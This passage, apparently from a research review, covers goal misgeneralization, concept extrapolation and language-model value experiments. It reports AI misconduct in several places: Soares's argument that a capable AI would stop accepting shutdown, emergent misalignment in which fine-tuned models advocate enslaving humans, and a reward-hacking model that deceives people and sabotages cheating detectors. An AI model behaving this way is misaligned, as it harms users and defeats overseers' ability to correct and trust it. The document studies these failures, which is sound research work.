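The policy of moving right did so well because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

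For the other two agents, the researchers collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any reward information. ACE compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two guesses about the goal, one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end and one that rewarded getting the coin. The hedging agent maximized the average of the two. For the last agent, a person saw a picture illustrating each guess and chose the coin. The agent then trained in the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using that guess as its reward.

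The claim in the paper's full title to solve goal misgeneralization is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in only one game, and the algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't easily examine it. Still, an agent that hedged without any human help achieved about three-fifths of the best agent's improvement over always moving right.

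The standard agent also kept its goal, in the sense that it kept doing what had always worked. The hedging agent did better because it also allowed for another interpretation of the goal that fit its past equally well. The same argument appears in an online discussion with Armstrong about the AI that learns from videos of happy people. Even if "make more videos" fits its training better, the AI will be safer if it pursues both videos and happy people.

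### What followed

Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explained how the algorithm works, though a patent was pending. The algorithm trains several classifiers on the same labelled examples, so that they all agree about the old cases. It then gives them new, unlabelled examples and trains them to disagree more confidently about the few on which they already disagree most. The classifiers should come to rely on different features, perhaps one on the bird and another on the background. Developers can then use a handful of labels to pick one, or treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

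The experiments used images and text, not agents acting in a world. In six datasets, two features that always agreed in training no longer did so afterwards. ACE needs an estimate of the minimum share of new cases in which the features will disagree. With an estimate of 10%, ACE outperformed the other methods when the features disagreed in 10% of new cases, but its performance fell as they disagreed more often. With an estimate of 50%, it did best when the features disagreed in at least half of new cases and poorly otherwise.

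The rival methods also depend on assumptions about the new cases. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues train several varied hypotheses and use a small amount of extra information to choose one. According to Daniels and colleagues, this works best when the features are unrelated in the new cases, while the method in *Agree to Disagree* works best when they are always opposed. An agent therefore has to know something about how new cases will differ from old ones before it can list sensible extensions of its values.

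Adding more candidates doesn't remove this difficulty. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* tested such methods on standard image datasets and found that keeping more hypotheses didn't solve their problems. Using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could cut accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Similarly, having twelve candidate readings of honesty instead of two doesn't help the nurse much if the right one isn't among them.

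Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a test closer to AI safety, in which a model has to detect tampering with the measurements used to judge a result. ACE did not use the suspect measurements but performed about as well as existing methods. The researchers call this an early application and say the method still has important limitations.

### Knowing when to ask

One human choice made a large difference in CoinRun, so an agent might ask for help when a value becomes unclear. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

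Getting help always improved the results, but an agent that asked when it was unsure of its next move did worse than one that asked at random, because it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual scene was no better than asking at random.

Trinh and colleagues think the agent had no internal representation of the coin. They trained two helpers on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One received the game's images and asked on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked less often with a coin (6.1% of the time) than without one (13.4%). It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

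This is a serious problem for an extrapolator. The agent couldn't consider whether its goal was the coin or the wall, because it had stopped noticing coins. ACE used saved images, which may be why it could recover the coin as a possible goal. A nurse in this position would need her old case notes as well as her present idea of honesty, because that idea may already have lost the feature that mattered.

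*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in classifiers that select which examples a person should label. A classifier that has learned a misleading feature can be highly confident about a large group of examples it gets wrong. It never selects those for labeling, and instead selects examples where it is unsure but already right.

Developers could look for the neglected cases themselves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an agent on the situations where its regret is highest, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best possible. Ordinary training maximizes the average score. Suppose each level is worth up to one point and the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in only 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average,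 and training may never correct so small a loss. An adversary that searches for high regret would keep presenting those levels.

An agent trained almost perfectly in this way will provably do almost as well as possible on any other mix of the same levels. Existing methods only approximate such training. In grid-world experiments they misgeneralized less than ordinary training did, but still misgeneralized sometimes. Developers must also be able to create the revealing situations and reliably reward the true goal in them. The method therefore still needs a judge who knows the answer, although the judge's work happens before release.

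Contrary cases also don't help much if the agent memorizes them as exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, studied classifiers trained on data where a misleading feature usually, but not always, gave the right answer. The classifiers learned a shared rule for the typical examples and fitted the rest one by one. Slight changes to an input flipped their answers far more often on the second group. When Kumar used this sensitivity to find the contrary examples and gave them more weight in training, accuracy on a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds rose from 57.3% to 80.8% for the group with the lowest accuracy. An AI could likewise memorize an exception for every dilemma its developers thought of and apply a crude rule to everything else.

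### The AI chief executive

In CoinRun, any person could say which goal was right, but Stuart Armstrong uses a stranger scenario to show that people don't always have an answer either. Developers train an AI to run a company and maximize its share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, rather than hacking the stock ticker. The bears act as companions and personal assistants, and the AI hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. Everything that follows is part of its plan. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only bears in existence. The bears are good listeners, run their owners' social media accounts very well, and bring them a lot of prestige.

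One of the two concepts that have splintered is benefit to shareholders, which used to go together with a high share price. Armstrong thinks people can deal with this by estimating what the bears are worth to their owners and comparing that with the lost shares. Hedging would also have blocked the plan, because an AI that added logarithms, as Armstrong suggests, would never accept a share price of zero.

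It's much harder to say whether anyone should make such bears. Armstrong is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but he points out that people keep pets, and he would want to know whether the bears can suffer or have preferences of their own. He could decide either way, and his answer might depend on how he first heard the story or which analogy he thought of first. For example, someone may approve of the bears if they think of pets but be horrified if they think of servants who can never leave.

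An outside judge's choice between candidates therefore need not reflect a settled view. If developers asked a hundred people about the bears, the answers the AI learned from would reflect the wording of the question as well as human values.

Armstrong finds it reassuring that people's extensions of their values are at least "non-stupid". People rarely conclude, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. He adds that their extensions don't tend to fail disastrously, at least when people have to carry out their plans. But he thinks people are more likely than AIs to extend their values into something actively evil. People usually have limited power and neighbours who object, so their record may be weak evidence of how the same judgment would work in a system without these constraints.

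A very capable AI couldn't avoid these cases by running a more ordinary company. Armstrong imagines it foreseeing that one of its recruits will spend the new salary on making the bears. It could hire someone else, but that has a downside, and every plan will have similar side effects. If the AI rejects any plan that is bad under even one of its candidate values, it may find no plan it can accept. If it averages the candidates, it will sometimes approve things that many people would have forbidden. Conservatism can keep a value from being reduced to its simplest interpretation, but somebody still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for it.

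### Whether values keep up with abilities

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares thinks an AI's values will fail to carry over to new situations just when its abilities do. He expects some system eventually to master fields such as physics and bioengineering far beyond its training, a leap in ability he calls the "sharp left turn". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies all of those lessons. He compares this to a well that a system slides into. The well doesn't determine the system's goals, and nothing comparable pulls them towards the ones its developers intended.

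His main analogy is evolution, which he and Yudkowsky also use to argue that an AI would correct itself by its own standards. Natural selection gave people hunger and a liking for sex, but people who learned about genetic fitness didn't start pursuing it. They invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. He expects the same of an AI whose developers have taught it, successfully as far as they can tell, to let them shut it down. Once the AI is capable enough, that habit will conflict with the usefulness of staying in operation, and the AI will abandon the habit.

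The people in the analogy extended their values rather well, from roasted meat to restaurants. But those values had only matched reproduction in the environment where they evolved, just as going right had matched getting the coin.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong answers Soares by describing a gain in ability as a change, presumably an improvement, in the agent's world-model. He agrees that things will go "hideously wrong" if the agent's goals stay defined in the terms of the old model. If developers can make the goals change along with the model, they will have solved part of the problem. He would treat willingness to accept correction the same way, by starting from the concept of a well-intentioned assistant, which has plenty of human examples, and extending it to a superhuman one.

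Armstrong accepts most of Soares's account of what happens by default, since he is proposing a skill for developers to build in. The mechanism for extending values would also have to keep working through the leap in ability.

Some of Soares's readers questioned his analogy between evolution and building AI. One argued that the two are alike in some ways but not others, and that any solution will exploit one of the differences. Another noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems learn a world-model and a reward function separately and then plan with both. He thought this should help values generalize, though not nearly enough. Armstrong's approach seems easier to apply to such a system, because developers would have a separate reward function to update.

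*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. In the discussion of that review, an optimist expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation of models and add what its training lacked. The reply, which its writer admits is an uncharitable paraphrase, is that the absence of a sharp left turn so far doesn't show there will never be one. Speed matters for an extrapolating AI because people have to judge its doubtful extensions, and they can review a few with each new model but not thousands in the same week.

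### Extended concepts under strong optimization

Ngo and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong concept of honesty can let bad plans through. The same is true of extended concepts, and the danger grows with the number of plans an AI considers. Suppose an AI wants its patients to be comfortable, and its concept of comfort is nearly right. One plan in a thousand is terrible but looks better by that concept than any good plan. If the AI considers ten plans, it has about a 1% chance of coming across such a plan. If it considers ten thousand with the same concept, it will almost certainly find several, and it will choose one of them because it looks so good.

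Keeping two candidate extensions of a concept helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rating a given plan excellent, and the AI accepts only plans that both rate excellent. Then both are wrong about only one plan in a million, so the AI can consider ten thousand plans with about a 1% chance of accepting a bad one.

But candidates that come from the same cases often make the same mistakes. "The patient says she is comfortable" and "the patient looks calm" are different readings of comfort, and heavy sedation could satisfy both. An algorithm that looks for candidates by their disagreement on new examples will separate these two only if its examples include a patient who meets one but not the other, and even then it won't learn that both can be wrong.

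A second value can restrain an AI here too. The nurse's truthfulness gives her a reason to keep a patient awake however she interprets comfort, and adding the logarithms of the two values would stop an AI from letting truthfulness fall to zero. But if the AI has come to measure truthfulness by the share of a patient's questions it answers honestly, it could wake the patient for five minutes a day, answer everything she asks, and sedate her again.

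## What language models do when they revise or extend their values

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun couldn't describe their goals or think about them. Language models can do both, at least in words, so a researcher can give a model control of its own instructions and watch what it does with them.

### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models rewrite their own system prompt, the text a model reads before each conversation that tells it how to behave. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, abandon it, or declare itself finished. After adopting a draft, it began another round, normally up to a limit of twenty.

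Stroganov tested six models with three different instructions, running each combination three times for a total of 54 runs. The first instruction set no goal and let the model choose what to do. The second told the model to create a happier version of itself, and the third told it to create a better version, with "better" left for the model to define.

| Model | Runs it declared finished, out of 9 | What happened to its prompts |
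|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | Stayed short, usually 90 to 280 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | Stayed short, and in one run shrank to 8 words |
| Grok-4 | 6 | Tended to grow, mostly by adding items to a list |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | Grew, in one run to about 2,800 words |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | Tended to grow, often with a new persona each time |
| GPT-4o | 1 | Stayed about the same length, with much of the wording new each time |

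The choice of model mattered more than the choice of instruction. The two Claude models abandoned about 70% of their drafts, whereas GPT-4o abandoned under 4%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the final prompts of at least five of each model's nine runs, and were usually there from the first version. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting (Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available), and each one's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The differences were small, but they suggest that the rewriting mostly brought out values the models already had from training.

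The stated values weren't completely stable, however. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had used in the previous version. When Stroganov asked for a better version, 99% of prompts mentioned the user, but only 31% did when the request was for a happier one. The values the models wrote down depended on the assignment, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean they had stopped caring about users in any lasting sense.

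### Shorter principles and longer lists

Claude Sonnet was told to become happier, and successive versions of its prompt were 269, 371, 188, 73, 50 and finally 8 words long: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The 8-word version looks like the best case for systematization. Claude Sonnet explained the last cuts by saying that values produce the right behaviour by themselves, so instructions for applying them are "overhead".

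But Sonnet didn't find one value that covered the others. Its first version named intellectual honesty, curiosity, authentic engagement and openness to uncertainty. Openness to uncertainty can count as part of caring about truth, and engagement as part of thinking together, but truth and curiosity are still separate in the final version. Most of what Sonnet removed was advice on how to behave. It could leave this out because training had already taught it to behave that way, just as a nurse can cross "wash your hands" off a checklist and still wash them.

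Grok-4 instead added to its values when asked for a better version of itself. In one run, it began with a single 78-word sentence and ended with a 212-word list that added values such as sustainability, privacy and mental health. In another, the only change in one round was to add "health literacy" to a line about intellectual matters, which the model described as a genuine step forward. That run did sort the values into named categories, which is a small move towards general values, but every item stayed on the list under its heading, so the headings did not make the list shorter.

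An agent with a strong preference for simplicity should have looked for something to replace a list like this as it grew long. Grok-4 never did, and when GPT-5.1 was asked to become happier, it added paragraph after paragraph, mostly giving itself permission to feel glad or to stop striving. Both behaviours are hard to explain if Ngo's account describes what capable models do when they reflect. Sonnet's behaviour is easier to explain, although Sonnet mostly deleted things.

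The experiment gave the models little occasion for concept extrapolation, because none of them faced a conflict they couldn't settle or had to decide what honesty means in a strange case. Some models did test their drafts on hard questions. Claude Opus asked its copy about secretly recording a colleague, then added that the recording would be legal. But afterwards it usually adopted a general statement of values rather than a more exact idea of honesty.

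Rewriting a prompt may also change very little about how a model acts. Stroganov tested this with pairs of successive prompt versions from the runs that asked for a better model. The model answered the same question under each version, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. GPT-4o's choice flipped in all 20 comparisons when the answers were shown in the other order, so it couldn't reliably tell them apart. GPT-5.1 preferred the older version's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer one's in 3. The models judged their own answers, and nobody checked those answers against an outside standard.

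The weights never changed, so the experiment shows what a model writes when given a blank page, but not whether it would lose a value. Three runs per combination is also very few, and all six models now have successors. Claude did much of the work of classifying values and helped write the paper. Stroganov acknowledges the possible bias, since two of the models tested were versions of Claude.

### Coherence is not simplicity

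Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's preferences fit together, and whether they fit better in larger models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y was

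P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The numbers predicted larger models' choices better, and larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

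Coherent preferences don't show that capable models systematize their values, because a coherent set of preferences can be arbitrarily complicated. If an agent has coherent preferences over 500 outcomes, one ranking settles all 124,750 pairwise comparisons, but that ranking need not follow any simple rule. Without ties, there are 500! possible rankings, and it takes about 3,770 yes-or-no answers to pick out one of them, whereas a short sentence is enough to describe a ranking by the number of lives saved. An agent with an arbitrary ranking and an agent that ranks outcomes by lives saved would both pass every test of coherence, but only the second has a simple value. A simple value doesn't guarantee coherent choices either, since a nurse who cares only about welfare can still choose differently depending on how someone describes the odds.

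It would be evidence of systematization if fewer considerations explained the utilities of more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues didn't measure that, but some of their results are relevant. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave AIs power without coercion, regardless of capability, and larger models were more opposed to coercive power. These results don't show preferences becoming more centred on power as models improve, which is the outcome Ngo worries about most. However, a forced choice between two sentences is a weak test of that.

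For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U = a ln N + b to the value a model placed on saving N lives. These curves often fitted very well, so two numbers could summarize the values of a whole series of outcomes. But each group had its own curve, from which they calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An agent that had systematized its concern for people into a concern for lives would need only one curve for all the groups.

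Critics disputed the calculation. The researchers had asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as one in which 600 Christians are saved or one in which 500 Muslims are, but didn't state that the other group would then die. When one critic added that statement, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. The models may originally have been choosing the more welcome piece of news. Mazeika replied that the team had tried several phrasings with similar results, and that the utilities stayed very stable through long coding sessions.

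Mazeika also said that when models reason before they answer, they value lives from different countries much more equally. This could be reflection, with a general principle about equal lives overriding quick reactions. It's the closest result in this research to what Ngo describes. But the models may also just have had time to recognize a question about discrimination and give the answer that training had rewarded.

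Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and found that larger models were more opposed to flips in their stronger preferences. This fits Ngo's expectation that early advanced systems will be conservative. It is weaker evidence about whether models would accept a simpler value that kept most of their strong preferences and overturned a few weak ones.

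Preferences that look coherent in forced choices can also be inconsistent when the questions ask for numbers. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be willing to pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models gave such figures on a person's behalf, no single utility function could faithfully reproduce them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about a model's own. It matters for an AI that extends people's values by asking a model what those people would want, because the answers may depend on how the AI asks.

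### Preferences that don't motivate

A ranking might describe how a model answers questions about outcomes without describing anything it pursues. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced choices. Some involved government policies, and others involved saving the lives of people of different religions or nationalities, or of different animal species. The fitted rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average.

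Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was written for. The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

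The models could do better work, since telling them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. When the prize supported a harmful cause, their work was worse than when there was no sponsor, winning only 40.5% of the comparisons. So the models processed what the prize was for, and some very broad aversion to harm affected their effort, but their detailed rankings did not.

This is a problem for anyone who treats the fitted utilities as terminal values. If a model ranks one country's citizens above another's but won't write a better essay to save them, the ranking may be closer to an opinion than a goal. Merging a thousand such opinions into a general one wouldn't give the model anything to maximize. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. A model that acts on its own for days, with real consequences,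 might behave differently.

### Thinking first doesn't close the gap

For a model to reason its way to new values, as Ngo suggests it might, its conclusions have to control its behavior.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 ordinary situations in which someone wants advice. For each situation, a model first stated which of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, the advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after reasoning in four steps. Two other models labelled the values in the advice.

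GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the stated values and the advice. Random labels would have scored about 0.30. On a shared set of 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen models, but slightly raised that of Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and excitement in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply, but it more often kept security and concern for everyone's welfare.

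Rakshit and colleagues call this a failure of deliberation. However, the drop is small, and a low score isn't always a fault. A nurse might say that advice to an exhausted student should encourage both achievement and security, think it over, and then talk only about sleep. She would have chosen between her values, which is one purpose of reflection. The labels are also imperfect, since agreement between the labelling models and people was only moderate after correcting for chance.

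Still, the result fits Kulveit's picture, in which a verbal part states principles and other parts do much of the acting. When Rakshit and colleagues tried to improve the match, correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. If models reached simple principles by reasoning, they might state them but keep advising people much as before. That would be reassuring only as long as training didn't teach them to act on their reasoning more consistently, which developers have good reasons to want.

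Repeated discussion also seems to shift stated values less than one might expect. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had models play about 1,200 characters with values taken from an international survey. The characters argued about subjects such as the retirement age and recorded after each conversation whether they meant to revise their values. Only 2% to 7% drifted over the whole series. But more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start, so the experiment is better evidence of how well models play characters than of what happens to values they actually hold.

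### Values set early in training

Most of these experiments do not change the models' weights. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values as training changed their weights. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to imitate example answers, the usual first step in turning a raw model into an assistant. During this training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

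The training examples quickly set the model's positions. When the smallest Llama model learned from real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. When the same model learned from machine-written tasks instead, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and its share of neutral answers barely increased.

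Developers usually follow this with preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. Bhatia and colleagues found that this step usually changed models' positions only slightly, though one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally weak effect to standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers take almost the same positions. When they built pairs with clearly different positions, preference training did change the models' positions, and the effect of the same pairs varied by training method.

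The models kept their early positions mainly because nothing in the training pushed against them. The first step moved the models fast, and the later step could move them too when the data favored different positions. The stability of the early positions is therefore not good evidence of the conservatism Ngo expects from small training updates. Bhatia and colleagues also looked at each subject separately, so their results don't show whether positions on immigration and abortion come from a shared principle.

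### When a narrow lesson spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one bad behavior can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave users harmful advice. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions.

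In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code, but its other answers stayed normal, which showed that the code itself wasn't the cause. In the first version, whenever the assistant wrote flawed code, it also harmed a user who trusted it. "Write flawed code" and "harm the user" therefore fitted the training equally well, and the model learned something closer to the second.

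This is the kind of situation Armstrong describes, in which an agent has learned from cases that allow more than one interpretation. But the training added a new tendency, and extending it overturned many of the model's old judgments about how to treat people, to the point that it recommended slavery. Concept extrapolation is supposed to preserve those judgments, so a model that had been extending its concept of helpfulness would not have made that recommendation.

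Ngo's account better explains why the lesson spread. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied the same effect with bad medical advice in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025). To make a model give bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without it, the model became misaligned in general. The generally misaligned model fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights, and it held up better when the researchers altered the weights slightly. This is good evidence that training can produce a broad disposition rather than a narrow one because the broad one is in some sense simpler.

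The model acquired a general tendency to be harmful, which competed with its old values but usually didn't override them, since most of its answers remained normal. This isn't systematization as Ngo defines it, because the model didn't come to represent honesty and kindness as special cases of something broader. It also didn't acquire the new tendency by thinking about its values.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a likely explanation based on the model's internal activity. The narrow training increased a pattern of activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters in the model's original training text. Artificially amplifying this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. The model had already learned what villains are like, and "act like a villain" was a simple way to account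 for flawed code that the user hadn't asked for. A few hundred examples of good answers largely restored good behaviour, which suggests that the old values had never gone away.

Training is probably best described as picking out a character the model could already play. As in systematization, the result was broad and could be stated briefly in concepts the model already had. It also depended entirely on what the examples seemed to illustrate, as in concept extension. Neither account anticipated that a model might already hold sets of values for many different characters and switch between them without building a new value.

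Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later found a similar effect in a more realistic setting (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it cheated just as much, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Similarly, a nurse whose manager rewards her for falsifying charts may decide that nobody at the hospital cares about patients and start cutting other corners. If she knows the false charts are for a training exercise, she can write them and still be honest with her patients.
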